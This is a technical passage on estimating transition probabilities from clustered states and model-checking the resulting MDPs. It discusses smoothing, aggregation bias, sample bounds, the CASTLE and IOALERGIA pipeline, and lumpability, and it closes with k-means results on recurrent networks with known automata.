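A related problem is the transition that never occurred although the action did. If 50 transitions include no crash, the estimate is 0, but a true crash rate of up to 5.8% is still compatible with the data at the 95% level. Laplace smoothing removes the zeros by adding 1 to every count:

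$$\hat P(j \mid i,a) = \frac{N(i,a,j) + 1}{N(i,a) + k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of clusters. As *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) points out, every entry of the transition matrix is then positive, so every state can reach every other. That is convenient for estimating how quickly a chain's distribution stops depending on its starting state, but it would give a crashed car a positive probability of driving on.

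Laplace smoothing can also outweigh the data when samples are small. Suppose there are 256 clusters and the 50 transitions observed from one of them reached only five. Smoothing then gives 82% of the probability to the 251 clusters never reached. If one of these is the crash state, it gets a probability of 1/306. If this were true at every step, the model would have a crash probability of about 28% within 100 steps, even with no crash in the data. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021), which checks networks using a learned Markov chain, does not use Laplace smoothing, so its sample bound needs no correction for the error that smoothing introduces.

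Small counts are most harmful when the checker searches for the best policy, because the search favours actions that did well in the data by chance. Suppose ten actions each fail 20% of the time and the data contain six trials of each. There is a 95% chance that at least one action has no recorded failures, and the checker will pick it. With 21 trials of each, the chance falls to 9%.

Choudhary and colleagues saw this effect. In an earlier model by other researchers, an action had to occur more than five times in a cluster to be admissible, and Choudhary and colleagues raised the threshold to 20. In the patient records, 77% of patients survived. The best policy in the model saves 88% with the threshold at 20 and 96% with the threshold at five. They suspect that the optimiser chose rare actions that had happened to turn out well. When they removed actions at random, the best policy's survival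 rate varied more in the low-threshold model, which supports this explanation. The random seed of the clustering made no significant difference across 30 versions of the model.

With the threshold at 20, Gross reports a maximum survival probability of 0.8751 and a minimum of 0.633, and calls these "hard bounds". They are exact for the counted table, but a different threshold would have moved the maximum by about eight percentage points, so the maximum is not a bound on what treatment can achieve for patients. Gross warns that clustering loses clinical detail and that the probabilities reflect medical practice from 2001 to 2012.

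### Recorded and imagined rollouts

Recorded rollouts measure the environment, at least in the situations the behaviour policy reached, but they are expensive, and crashes in them are rare or undesirable. Imagined rollouts need only computing time. The analyst can start them from any latent state, try any action there, and repeat the same step a thousand times. Some sampling is necessary even with full access to the network, because calculating an exact transition probability between two clusters would require summing over all possible next codes, which are too many to list.

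However, counting more imagined transitions reduces sampling error but does not correct errors in the world model. If a car's brakes fail 2% of the time and the world model has learned 0.5%, a million imagined transitions will give an estimate very close to 0.5%.

Missing data is also easier to notice in recorded transitions than in imagined rollouts. For the rarely used shortcut in Delgrange's delivery-robot example, a table of recorded transitions would have a gap, which the analyst would at least notice. Imagined rollouts fill that gap with the world model's extrapolation. Adding the two kinds of counts has a similar effect. With 10,000 recorded and 990,000 imagined transitions, 99% of the counts come from the world model.

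### What the counts estimate

With enough data the ratio settles down, but the number it approaches is an average. Each latent state $z$ in cluster $i$ has its own probability $P(j \mid z,a)$ of moving to cluster $j$. The count mixes these according to how often the agent took action $a$ in each:

$$\hat P(j \mid i,a) \approx \sum_{z \in i} w(z,a)\, P(j \mid z,a)$$

The weight $w(z,a)$ is the share of the $N(i,a)$ observations that came from $z$, and it depends on the behaviour policy. (Theory on quantised MDPs, which a later section covers, describes the limit in general.)

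Suppose that a cluster contains two latent states, and that braking fails with probability 0.02 in state 1 and 0.30 in state 2.

| Source of the transitions | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Nine in ten from state 1 | 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048 |
| Half from each state | 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.16 |
| All from state 2 | 0.30 |

All three numbers are correct for the policy that produced the data, but they can be wrong for a different policy. Suppose the model checker uses 0.048 from the first data set and selects a policy that always arrives in state 2. If the car brakes there ten times, the finite model gives a 39% chance of at least one failure, while the true figure is 97%. Collecting more data with the old policy would not correct this error, because the estimate would stay near 0.048.

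The weights can also differ between actions, which is why Starre and colleagues define them separately for each. The behaviour policy usually chooses actions based on the full latent state, not just the cluster. Suppose steering and braking fail equally often in each state, but the policy mostly brakes in state 1 and mostly steers in state 2. If nine in ten steering attempts come from state 2, the estimated failure probability is 0.272 for steering and 0.048 for braking. The checker will choose braking, although the two actions are equally good. In hospital data, a drug that doctors reserve for the sickest patients in a cluster can look harmful for the same reason.

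Choosing actions at random would remove this false difference. The algorithm in *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does this in its first phase, while gathering data for its clusters. But the weights still depend on which latent states random actions reach, and a car that steers at random will rarely get into the situations that a skilled driver meets. The paper also studies an easier setting than a world model's latent space. In a block MDP, each observation comes from one of a few hidden states. All observations of the same hidden state have the same future, so the weights don't matter once the clusters match the hidden states.

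The weights of the states in a cluster can change from one step to the next even if the policy stays the same. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four states, two of which share a cluster B. Under random actions the agent is in each of the two equally often, so the estimated probability that one of the actions moves it from B to cluster A is 0.5. But if the agent has just come from A by the other action, the first action is certain to take it back. The correct probability still depends on how the agent entered B even after it repeats the other action there any number of times, so no fixed number of remembered steps is enough.

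Comparing the finite model with the data it came from will not expose such errors. Suppose that every rollout runs to an ending and the analyst keeps every pair. Let $v_j$ be the average number of visits to cluster $j$ per rollout, $d_j$ the share of rollouts that start there, and $\hat\pi(a \mid i)$ the share of visits to cluster $i$ in which the agent chose $a$. Each visit is either a start or an arrival from somewhere, so

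$$v_j = d_j + \sum_{i,a} v_i\, \hat\pi(a \mid i)\, \hat P(j \mid i,a)$$

The expected visits in the finite model satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution. Under the behaviour policy, the finite model therefore reproduces the crash rate of the data exactly, even if the latent states are assigned to clusters at random. Dropping rare pairs makes the match inexact. In ICU-Sepsis, which leaves out rare actions and some states, the doctors' estimated policy has a survival rate of 0.78, close to the 0.77 in the records, but its episodes last 9.22 steps on average instead of 13.27.

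Measuring transitions from a single representative point in each cell removes the behaviour policy from the estimate. *Constructing MDP Abstractions Using Data with Formal Guarantees* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2022) defines its finite MDPs this way. The method requires starting the system at the chosen point, which is easy in a world model but often impossible in the real environment. The estimate then depends on the choice of point instead of the weights. With state 1 as the representative, the failure probability would be 0.02.

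### How many transitions are enough

Sampling error is the best understood of the three errors. The usual measure is the L1 error, the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and the true probabilities of all next clusters. An L1 error of 0.1 means that the probability of any set of next clusters is off by at most 0.05. For $N$ independent samples from one distribution over $k$ clusters, a standard inequality, which Starre and colleagues quote from Weissman and others, states that

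$$\Pr\left(\lVert \hat P - P \rVert_1 \ge \varepsilon\right) \le (2^k - 2)\, e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$$

Setting the right side equal to the failure probability $\delta$ that the analyst accepts and solving for $N$ gives

$$N = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\ln(2^k - 2) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

For 256 clusters, an L1 error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01, each combination of cluster and action needs 200 × (177.4 + 4.6), or about 36,400, samples. With three actions there are 768 combinations, which need about 28 million transitions in total. If the 1% failure probability must cover all 768 estimates at once, the total rises to about 29 million.

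CASTLE used 256 clusters, three actions and about 490,000 steps for Mountain Car, an average of 638 steps per pair of cluster and action. With that many steps, the inequality guarantees only that the L1 error is below about 0.76, where the largest possible error is 2. The policies still did reasonably well, which suggests that not every probability has to be accurate for this task.

The required number of samples is high partly because the inequality covers the worst case. If the analyst knew in advance that only ten next clusters were possible, about 2,300 samples per combination would be enough. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) also derives tighter bounds, with larger gains when there are many categories. But tighter bounds can reduce the number of samples only so far, because if transitions really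 spread evenly over 256 clusters, the average L1 error is still 0.1 after about 16,200 samples.

The calculation also assumes that the data cover all combinations equally, but a behaviour policy rarely visits them equally. If a combination comes up once in 100,000 steps, collecting its 36,400 samples takes about 3.6 billion steps. An L1 error of 0.1 may also be too coarse, since it allows a crash probability of 0.001 to appear as 0.05. Estimating a probability of 0.001 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 samples. An analyst can give the checker a range for each probability instead of a single estimate, which makes the model an interval MDP.

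### Samples that depend on one another

The inequality requires independent samples. Transitions counted between the true states of a finite MDP normally meet this requirement because of the Markov property, but Starre and colleagues show that transitions counted between clusters can violate it.

Their counterexample has four states and one action. States 1 and 2 form cluster A, state 3 is cluster B and state 4 is cluster C. From state 1 the system moves to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. From state 2 these probabilities are reversed. B always leads to state 1, and C to state 2.

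The system starts in state 1, and an observer who sees only the clusters records where it goes each time it leaves A. The first move goes to B with probability 0.6. The second move starts from state 1 with probability 0.6 and from state 2 with probability 0.4, so it goes to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A first move to B always brings the system back to state 1, so both moves go to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the moves were independent, this probability would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The samples are therefore dependent, and the standard inequality no longer applies.

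Starre and colleagues repair the bound with martingales, which need a weaker condition than independence. Give each next cluster a sign, +1 or −1. For every observed transition, take the sign of the cluster that the system reached and subtract the average sign to be expected from the latent state it left. This difference is never larger than 2, and its expected value is zero whatever happened before, because the subtraction already takes account of the hidden state. A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far its sum can drift from zero. The L1 error is the largest average difference over all $2^k$ ways of choosing the signs, so adding up their failure probabilities gives

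$$\delta = 2^k e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8}$$

The exponent contains 1/8 instead of 1/2, so the analyst needs four times as many samples. The example with 256 clusters needs about 145,600 samples per combination and 112 million in total.

This bound limits the distance between the count-based estimates and the weighted average over the latent states that the agent visited. In the four-state example, the estimated probability of moving from A to B approaches 0.5 in the long run, because the system leaves A equally often from states 1 and 2. But the true probability is 0.6 after each return from B and 0.4 after each return from C, so 0.5 is wrong in both cases, however much data is collected.

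To say anything about performance in the original system, Starre and colleagues have to assume that the clusters are good. For any two states in a cluster, the expected rewards may differ by at most $\eta_R$, and the probabilities of moving to any given cluster by at most $\eta_T$. Their guarantee for R-MAX then includes a loss of up to

$$3\left(T\eta_R + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,\eta_T\, k\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps over which they measure performance. The number of samples does not appear in this expression. For the two latent states with failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0.30, $\eta_T$ is at least 0.28. Even with $\eta_T = 0.001$, identical rewards within each cluster, 256 clusters and 100 steps, the loss term is about 3,800, although the total reward over 100 steps cannot exceed 100.

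## Checking the finite model and using the resulting policy: the CASTLE system

After counting the transition probabilities, the analyst can give the table to a model checker. The invented car's crash property had a limit of 100 steps, but many tasks have no natural limit, so the question is whether the agent ever reaches a goal. In PRISM's notation, this query is `Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]`, which model checkers usually answer with value iteration.

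### Value iteration on a cluster model

Take an invented lander whose latent states form four clusters: off-centre, above the pad, landed and crashed. It can descend slowly or fast, and the counts give these transition probabilities:

| Cluster | Action | To landed | To crashed | To above the pad | To off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-centre | Slow | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Off-centre | Fast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
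| Above the pad | Slow | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Above the pad | Fast | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Value iteration starts by assigning 1 to the "landed" cluster and 0 to every other cluster. It then repeatedly applies the same recursion as for the car.

| Rounds | Off-centre | Above the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.826 | 0.859 |
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.874 |
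| Limit | 0.875 | 0.875 |

A lander that always descends slowly eventually gets above the pad, so both clusters have the same value $v$. Solving $v = 0.7 + 0.2v$ gives $v = 0.875$, which confirms the limit.

A checker commonly stops iterating once the values barely change between rounds. This works well for the lander, because the remaining error is only 1.5 times the last change. But cluster models often have high-probability self-loops. If the agent stays in a cluster with probability 0.999 and otherwise reaches the goal, the remaining error is 999 times the last change, so stopping when the change falls to one millionth leaves an error of about 0.001. PRISM and Storm also offer interval iteration, which adds a second sequence that approaches the answer from above and stops when the two sequences nearly meet.

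In each cluster, the policy takes the action with the highest value, which here is "slow" in both. With only one step left, "fast" would be better above the pad (0.75 against 0.70), so a policy for a property with a step limit may need to count steps. Without a limit, landing sooner adds no value. If the lander could also hover above the pad indefinitely, hovering would have the value 0.875 too, because the calculation assumes that the lander descends later. But a policy that always hovers never lands, so the checker has to break such ties carefully.

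### Running the policy outside the model

The checker outputs a list with one action per cluster. To use it, the analyst computes the latent state from the latest observation, applies the scaling and projection used before clustering, finds the nearest cluster centre and takes the action listed for that cluster. The pseudocode of Hudák and colleagues also encodes the observation and then looks up the action, but their small discrete world model needs no clustering.

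Such a policy is constant inside each cell and can change abruptly at a boundary. A car whose latent state drifts back and forth across a boundary may alternate between braking and accelerating, even though its situation hardly changes.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result of a Storm check as the exact probability that the property holds within the model. Apart from numerical error, 0.875 is exact in this sense. It does not measure how often the real lander lands under the policy, and there is a general reason to expect that rate to be lower.

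### Why the best computed probability tends to be too high

As in the sepsis model, the search for the best policy favours actions that did well in the data by chance. It does so even if every single estimate is correct on average. If $\hat q_a$ is the estimated success probability of action $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat q_a\right] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\hat q_a\right]$$

because the maximum is never smaller than the estimate for the action that is truly best.

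The excess accumulates along a path. For example, an agent might have to pass through ten clusters in a row, with four actions in each. Every action moves it to the next cluster with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in failure, so every policy reaches the end with probability 0.35. With 50 trials of each action, the best-looking action in a cluster has an estimated success rate of 0.94 on average, and the checker computes an average maximum probability of 0.55 for reaching the end. With 500 trials of each action, that average is still 0.41. If each cluster had only one action, it would be 0.35, the true value.

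For a safety check, the direction of the error depends on the query. The highest crash probability over all policies tends to be too high, so that error is on the cautious side. The lowest crash probability and the crash probability of a policy that the checker selected for safety both tend to be too low. Aggregation error can have the same effect, since an action may look good only because it works in some of the cluster's states.

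Running the selected policy helps correct the model when it overestimates an action's success rate. The agent keeps trying that action, and the new data lowers the estimate towards the true rate. Underestimates aren't corrected this way, because the policy doesn't choose the underrated actions. CASTLE, a system that Martin Tappler and three colleagues in Graz published in 2023, is built around this cycle of checking the model, running the policy and relearning the model.

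### From rollouts to labelled traces

CASTLE clusters the states that an environment returns, not the latent states of a neural network, but it carries out the rest of the procedure, from collecting rollouts to computing a policy with PRISM.

For each of four control tasks, the developers downloaded a trained agent and started with 2,500 of its rollouts. CASTLE can reduce the dimension of the states with linear discriminant analysis (LDA) or hand-picked features. To test hand-picked features, the developers train a small decision tree to predict the agent's action from them. They accept the features if this tree predicts about as well as one that uses all the variables. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, estimates that the manual work takes a few hours.

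K-means then assigns each state a cluster number, and CASTLE adds the labels "init", "goal" and "bad". A Mountain Car rollout becomes a trace that starts with "init, left, cluster 1, right, cluster 1" and ends with "right, cluster 15 and goal". All rollouts start from the same "init" state, so the transitions out of it also describe the random starting positions.

### Splitting clusters by what happens next

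CASTLE passes the traces to IOALERGIA, which can divide one cluster into several model states, instead of counting transitions between clusters directly. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, designed the algorithm to learn an MDP from sequences of actions and labels.

IOALERGIA first arranges the traces in a prefix tree. Traces with the same beginning share a path from the root until they first differ, so each node represents one history. The algorithm counts the traces that follow each branch. Dividing these counts by their totals would give an MDP, but it would have no cycles and could only repeat histories in the data.

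To generalise, the algorithm goes through the tree and compares each node with the model states it has accepted so far. It merges the node with a state if the two have the same label, similar frequencies for every action and next label, and successors that pass the same test. A node that matches no accepted state becomes a new one. Suppose that the traces contain an action $m$ times at one node and $n$ times at the other, and that a given next label followed in shares $p$ and $q$ of these cases. The two shares count as similar if

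$$|p - q| < \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes merging easier.

IOALERGIA can correct some of the errors that clustering introduces. In the four-state counterexample of Starre and colleagues, cluster A leads to B with probability 0.6 after a return from B and 0.4 after a return from C. Plain counting gives 0.5 in both cases. IOALERGIA can keep two versions of A, one for each history, if it has enough data to tell them apart.

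With CASTLE's setting of $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the test needs 300 observations on each side to detect this difference, and 153 on each side to separate the two braking situations with failure rates of 0.02 and 0.30. With eleven observations each, two nodes pass the test even if one always leads to the goal and the other never does. The algorithm merges nodes unless it finds evidence against merging, and such evidence is scarce deep in the tree. Mao and colleagues take the counts from the original tree, where every node is a single history. CASTLE gathered at most 3,750 rollouts per task, so no more than 24 nodes at any depth can have at least 153 observations.

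Mao and colleagues state that, as the data grow without limit, the learned model's highest and lowest probabilities of satisfying any linear temporal logic property approach the true ones. This holds only if every action appears infinitely often in the data and the history of actions and labels always determines the true state. Clusters of continuous states rarely meet the second condition.

Another test used a simulated slot machine whose middle reel had two kinds of bar symbol that looked the same but changed the odds on the other reels. The learned models merged the two kinds. They still approximated the highest and lowest chances of each prize well from the starting state, but they were badly wrong in some later situations. For two configurations in which a player already had two bars, the true chance of completing three was 0.30, and the learned models gave between 0.03 and 0.09.

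### Tracking a belief and learning again

PRISM computes, for every state of the learned MDP, the action with the highest probability of ever reaching "goal". The simple rule of finding the cluster and taking its action no longer works, because one cluster may correspond to several model states with different actions. The environment can also enter a cluster that the model considers impossible at that point. CASTLE therefore keeps a belief, a probability distribution over model states, and updates it at each step:

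1. Add up the belief behind each action, draw an action with these probabilities, and carry it out.
2. Measure the distance from the new environment state to every cluster centre, and fit a normal distribution to these distances.
3. For each model state that the action can lead to, multiply the old belief by the share of the fitted distribution that lies farther away than that state's centre.
4. Keep the four most probable states and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1.

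The update deliberately leaves out the model's transition probabilities and weights the possible successors using only the observed state. This weighting favours closer successors only mildly. For example, if one successor's centre is closer than 98% of the fitted distribution and another's is at the average distance, their weights are 0.98 and 0.5, so the more distant state still gets about a third of the belief.

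PRISM computes the probability for a policy that always knows the model state and always takes the same action there, but the policy that runs in the environment chooses at random among the actions of up to four states.

CASTLE then runs the policy for 50 episodes, uses the existing clusters to convert them to traces, adds these to the old data and learns a new MDP. The developers repeated this 25 times for three tasks and 15 times for the fourth. Since the cluster centres don't move, a region that the original agent never visited stays part of whatever cluster it fell into.

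### Results on four control tasks

In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height. In Cartpole, it balances a pole on a moving cart. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* reports these averages over five experiments per task:

| Task and reduction | Clusters | Model states | Reward of best policy | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, manual | 256 | 472 | −113 ± 41 | 42% in 100 steps, 82% in 130 |
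| Acrobot, LDA | 256 | 482 | −156 ± 63 | 4% in 100 steps, 35% in 130 |
| Lunar Lander, manual | 512 | 1,122 | 213 ± 80 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander, LDA | 512 | 1,100 | 103 ± 138 | 35% |
| Mountain Car, none | 256 | 363 | −136 ± 28 | 42% |
| Cartpole, none | 128 | 213 | 195 ± 18 | 88% |

The Lunar Lander entry should probably be 1,024 clusters. Muškardin's later account gives that number with otherwise identical results, and the cluster numbers in one of its charts go up to 970. The 42% for Mountain Car can hardly be the share of episodes in which the car reached the top. Each step loses one point and an episode ends after 200 steps, so if 58% of episodes had timed out, the others would have needed only about 48 steps on average. The agent that supplied the rollouts needed about 110. The figure may refer to a stricter target.

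Clustering keeps the models small. Every observed state was unique, so without clustering the learned MDPs would have had between 210,000 and 560,000 states. Some policies also performed well compared with neural agents. With manual features, the Lunar Lander policy earned more reward than two of three trained agents, although CASTLE maximises only the chance of reaching the goal, not the reward.

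The choice of features mattered more than anything else the developers varied. Replacing manual features with LDA cut the success rate in Lunar Lander from 81% to 35%, perhaps because LDA keeps at most three of the eight dimensions. Neither policy crashed the lander. Failed attempts with the better policy ended with the lander hovering near the pad, which the objective does little to discourage because it has no time limit or reward for speed.

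Policies also earned more reward when the model had more clusters. Mountain Car policies did better with 256 clusters than with 128 or 64, and Cartpole policies did better with 128 than with 64 or 32. The developers attribute the improvement to finer distinctions between states.

The CASTLE paper describes the amount of data the system uses as comparable to that of deep reinforcement learning. For Mountain Car, it used about 490,000 steps, compared with a million to train the neural agent. But the 490,000 steps don't include the training of that agent, which supplied the initial rollouts.

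### Good policies from wrong probabilities

All these results come from running the policies. The study does not compare the probabilities PRISM computed with observed frequencies, so it does not establish that those probabilities were accurate. A policy depends only on which action ranks highest in each state, and large errors in the probabilities can leave that ranking unchanged.

For example, if we halve every landing probability in the invented lander's table and add the difference to the crash probabilities, "slow" remains the best action in both clusters, but the maximum landing probability falls from 0.875 to 0.4375. Both tables produce the same policy and therefore the same test flights, so successful flights cannot show which table is right.

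The 2024 conference version of *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* also uses CASTLE to compare two neural agents, an application that does not depend on accurate probabilities. A CASTLE policy steers the system into a chosen cluster, one of the agents takes over, and the testers record whether it fails. Muškardin reports that two Lunar Lander agents with almost equal average rewards had significantly different failure rates when they took over in eight of ten clusters. The procedure checked for significance after every run and stopped at the first positive result, which raises the false-positive rate above the nominal 5%. Still, the same agent failed more often in all eight cases, which would be unlikely by chance.

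Nie, Du and Zhao (2024), in *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the comparison that is missing for CASTLE. They cluster the states of simulated cars, count transitions and set PRISM's results beside real values. One of their clusterings uses ordinary Euclidean distance. Another uses a distance that includes differences in rewards and transition probabilities. For a car at an intersection, within 60 steps, they report:

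| Query | Euclidean distance | Distance with rewards and transitions | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest crash probability | 18.73% | 19.35% | 20.80% |
| Highest probability of reaching the destination | 0.17% | 4.50% | 4.60% |

With Euclidean distance, the same finite model estimates the crash rate to within about two percentage points, but its estimate of the arrival rate is too low by a factor of 27. An accurate estimate for one property is therefore no evidence that the estimate for another will be accurate. The other distance does much better here, but it was less accurate in a cruise-control task with a real crash rate of 0.00%, where it gave 0.19% and Euclidean distance gave 0.06%.

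All four computed probabilities in the table are below the real value. If the real values are frequencies under the trained controller, a correct model would have given a maximum crash probability of at least 20.80%, because the maximum over all policies can't be lower than the probability under one of them. A user who took the computed maximum as a worst case would therefore have underestimated the risk.

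### Published practice on world-model latents

A search of preprints found none that clusters the latent states of a trained Dreamer-type model, counts transitions, checks the resulting MDP and runs the policy. Such work may exist under another description. Several related studies cover parts of the procedure.

*ReGA* (2025) clusters a language model's internal activations into the states of a Markov chain, which has no actions to choose between. Each state's safety score is the share of safe inputs in its cluster, and ReGA uses the chain to flag harmful inputs. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) checks a system through a learned latent space, but divides that space into regions that line up with the goal and the unsafe areas instead of running k-means. It treats everything outside the modelled part of the space as unsafe.

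Hudák and colleagues presented work in progress in May 2026 that comes closest to using a Dreamer-type model. After first experiments with handwritten digits, they built a prototype that learns a small discrete model, uses Storm to compute a policy on it, and collects more data with that policy. On Cartpole, the policies were competitive with those of a standard neural method, even though the learned model was imprecise.

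The prototype was unstable, however. Storm's policies always take the same action in a given state, so they explored little, and adding random actions helped only somewhat. The trained encoder often mapped nearly all observations to a few abstract states. Imagined sequences also drifted from the expected ones unless the researchers decoded each predicted state into an observation and encoded it again. In the digit experiment, only about ten of the 256 possible states decoded to clear images, and the researchers warn that even a small probability of entering one of the others could be fatal for model checking. They propose instead to train only the encoder and decoder as neural networks and to learn the transitions with IOALERGIA.

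## When a clustering preserves the dynamics, and how often k-means achieves it

A cluster model matches the world model under every policy, apart from sampling error, if all the latent states in each cluster behave alike. Theorists defined "alike" exactly long before neural world models existed. The best evidence on how often k-means produces such clusters comes from small recurrent networks for which researchers already knew the correct grouping of states.

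### The exact condition

For a Markov chain, which has no actions, the condition is lumpability. Any two states $z$ and $z'$ in the same cluster must have the same total probability of moving into each cluster $j$:

$$\sum_{y \in j} P(y \mid z) = \sum_{y \in j} P(y \mid z')$$

The two states may lead to different members of $j$, as long as the totals agree. In an MDP, the equation has to hold for every action. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (Biza, Platt and colleagues, 2020) defines bisimulation to also require that the two states have the same expected reward for each action. A query about crashes uses labels instead of rewards, so all states in a cluster must have the same labels.

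If the condition holds, the behaviour policy does not affect what the counts converge to, because a weighted average of equal numbers does not depend on the weights.

Biza and colleagues illustrate bisimulation with Column World, a grid of three columns and 30 rows. The agent moves one cell at a time and earns a reward of 1 for any action in the right-hand column. The row makes no difference, so the 90 cells reduce to three abstract states, one per column. The top and bottom cells of a column are equivalent even though they are 29 moves apart.

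Splitting a valid cluster can break the condition. If an analyst divides the left column into an upper and a lower half, moving down from row 15 enters the lower half, while moving down from row 14 does not. Predictions about columns stay correct, however, because every cell in either half still has the same probability of reaching each column. In general, a property can still be checked correctly with extra clusters if each one lies inside a single block of a valid grouping and the property refers only to those blocks.

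### Allowing small differences

Trained networks rarely produce exactly equal probabilities, so theorists allow a tolerance, such as the limits $\eta_R$ and $\eta_T$ that Starre and colleagues place on differences in reward and in transition probability within a cluster. Setting both to zero gives bisimulation again. (The next section covers how much value a cluster model can lose for given tolerances.)

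With a tolerance, there may be no single best grouping. Suppose braking fails with probability 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 in three latent states, and the tolerance $\eta_T$ is 0.05. The states with 0.02 and 0.06 can share a cluster, and so can those with 0.06 and 0.10, but all three cannot. The condition also depends on the clusters at both ends of a transition, so reassigning one latent state can change whether a distant cluster satisfies it.

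### Distance and behaviour

A hypothetical car has three latent states and one action. Brightness dominates the image, so the single latent coordinate mostly reflects whether the car is in a tunnel.

| Latent state | Coordinate | To dry, daylight | To icy, daylight | To dry, tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, daylight | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Icy road, daylight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Dry road, tunnel | 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

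With $k=2$, k-means groups the two daylight states, which gives a sum of squares of 0.005. This grouping fails the condition because the car enters the tunnel with probability 0.4 from the dry road and 0.1 from the icy one, so $\eta_T$ is 0.3. Grouping the two dry states gives a sum of squares of 12.5 but is exactly lumpable, because both states lead to ice with probability 0.1 and to a dry road with probability 0.9. If the tunnel charges a toll, counted as a negative reward, this grouping is still lumpable but is no longer a bisimulation.

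When the condition fails, the next cluster also depends on the history, as in Starre and colleagues' counterexample. With the daylight states merged, the car has a 0.325 chance of entering the tunnel at the first step after leaving it. This chance falls towards 0.23 the longer the car stays in daylight, because the road is then more likely to be icy.

An algorithm that receives only the coordinates cannot find the better grouping. Biza and colleagues therefore train the encoder and the clusters together, and compare two methods. One uses a Gaussian mixture, which pulls the vectors into groups but ignores transitions. The other uses a hidden Markov model, which adds a transition table for each action, so training favours encodings in which the current group and the action predict the next group. They prove that every optimum of the second method is a bisimulation, under idealised assumptions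 that include deterministic transitions. When they gave it six groups for Column World, each group fell within one of the three columns, which is redundant but valid. Clustering a world model after training does not push the encoder towards groups that predict transitions.

### Recurrent networks with known automata

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested clustering on networks trained to recognise 59 regular languages, whose smallest automata are known and have at most 12 states. One of these languages consists of the strings in which two symbols each occur an even number of times. Its smallest automaton has four states, one for each combination of odd and even counts, and a network that has learned the language must keep track of the same four cases in its hidden vector.

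The researchers trained 1,416 networks of four types on random strings of up to 15 symbols, and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. They ran each network and its automaton side by side on 2,000 strings. This produced about 10,000 different hidden vectors per network, each labelled with the automaton's state at that moment. The clustering algorithms received the vectors without the labels.

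To score a cluster $i$, the researchers measured how much it mixes automaton states. If $p_q$ is the share of its vectors that belong to automaton state $q$, and the automaton has $n$ states, the ambiguity of the cluster is

$$\mathrm{amb}(i) = -\sum_q p_q \log_n p_q$$

A cluster scores 0 if all its vectors belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all $n$ states. With four states, a cluster split evenly between two of them scores 0.5, and one split 90 to 10 scores 0.23. The weighted ambiguity of a clustering is the average of its clusters' scores, weighted by cluster size, and is 0 for a perfect clustering.

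A perfect clustering may have more clusters than the automaton has states, but each cluster lies inside one state, which is the harmless case from Column World. When the researchers built automata from such clusterings and minimised them, they recovered the correct automata.

Ambiguity scores above 0 are harder to interpret because they are averages, while $\eta_T$ is a worst case. In a deterministic automaton, two states can move to different successors with certainty on the same symbol, so a cluster that is 99% pure can still have an $\eta_T$ of 1.

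K-means did badly with as many clusters as automaton states and improved steadily as the number rose:

| Clusters | Average number | Perfect clusterings | Mean weighted ambiguity | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 8.5 | 4% | 0.395 | 0.93 |
| $2n$ | 16 | 15% | 0.200 | 0.92 |
| $4n$ | 33 | 32% | 0.068 | 0.90 |
| $6n$ | 50 | 47% | 0.032 | 0.88 |
| $8n$ | 67 | 58% | 0.018 | 0.67 |

This is probably because networks store more than they need. Muškardin and colleagues also built networks by hand, which form one cluster for each pair of automaton state and input symbol. With six symbols, that makes six clusters per state.

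For an automaton with eight states, a mean of 0.018 corresponds to clusters in which about 0.6% of the vectors belong to a second state. If such vectors occurred independently, a run of 100 steps would still have about a 45% chance of including at least one. The worst case of 0.67 corresponds to an even mix of four of the eight states in every cluster.

Logistic regression did much better. It uses the labels to fit flat boundaries between the automaton's states, and it separated them perfectly in 91% of the networks. K-means also draws flat boundaries, so in at least a third of the networks, k-means with $8n$ clusters missed a clean division that existed. The distances between hidden vectors, which k-means relies on, did not reveal that division.

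Mean shift scored higher still, with 99% perfect clusterings at its narrowest window, but it used 391 clusters on average, and in one case 1,448, for a reduced sample of about 2,500 vectors. A cluster with a single vector always has an ambiguity of 0, so much of this success is automatic. The study also scores each clustering on the same vectors that produced it, so the tiny clusters are not tested on new data. With the software library's default window, mean shift put almost everything into one cluster.

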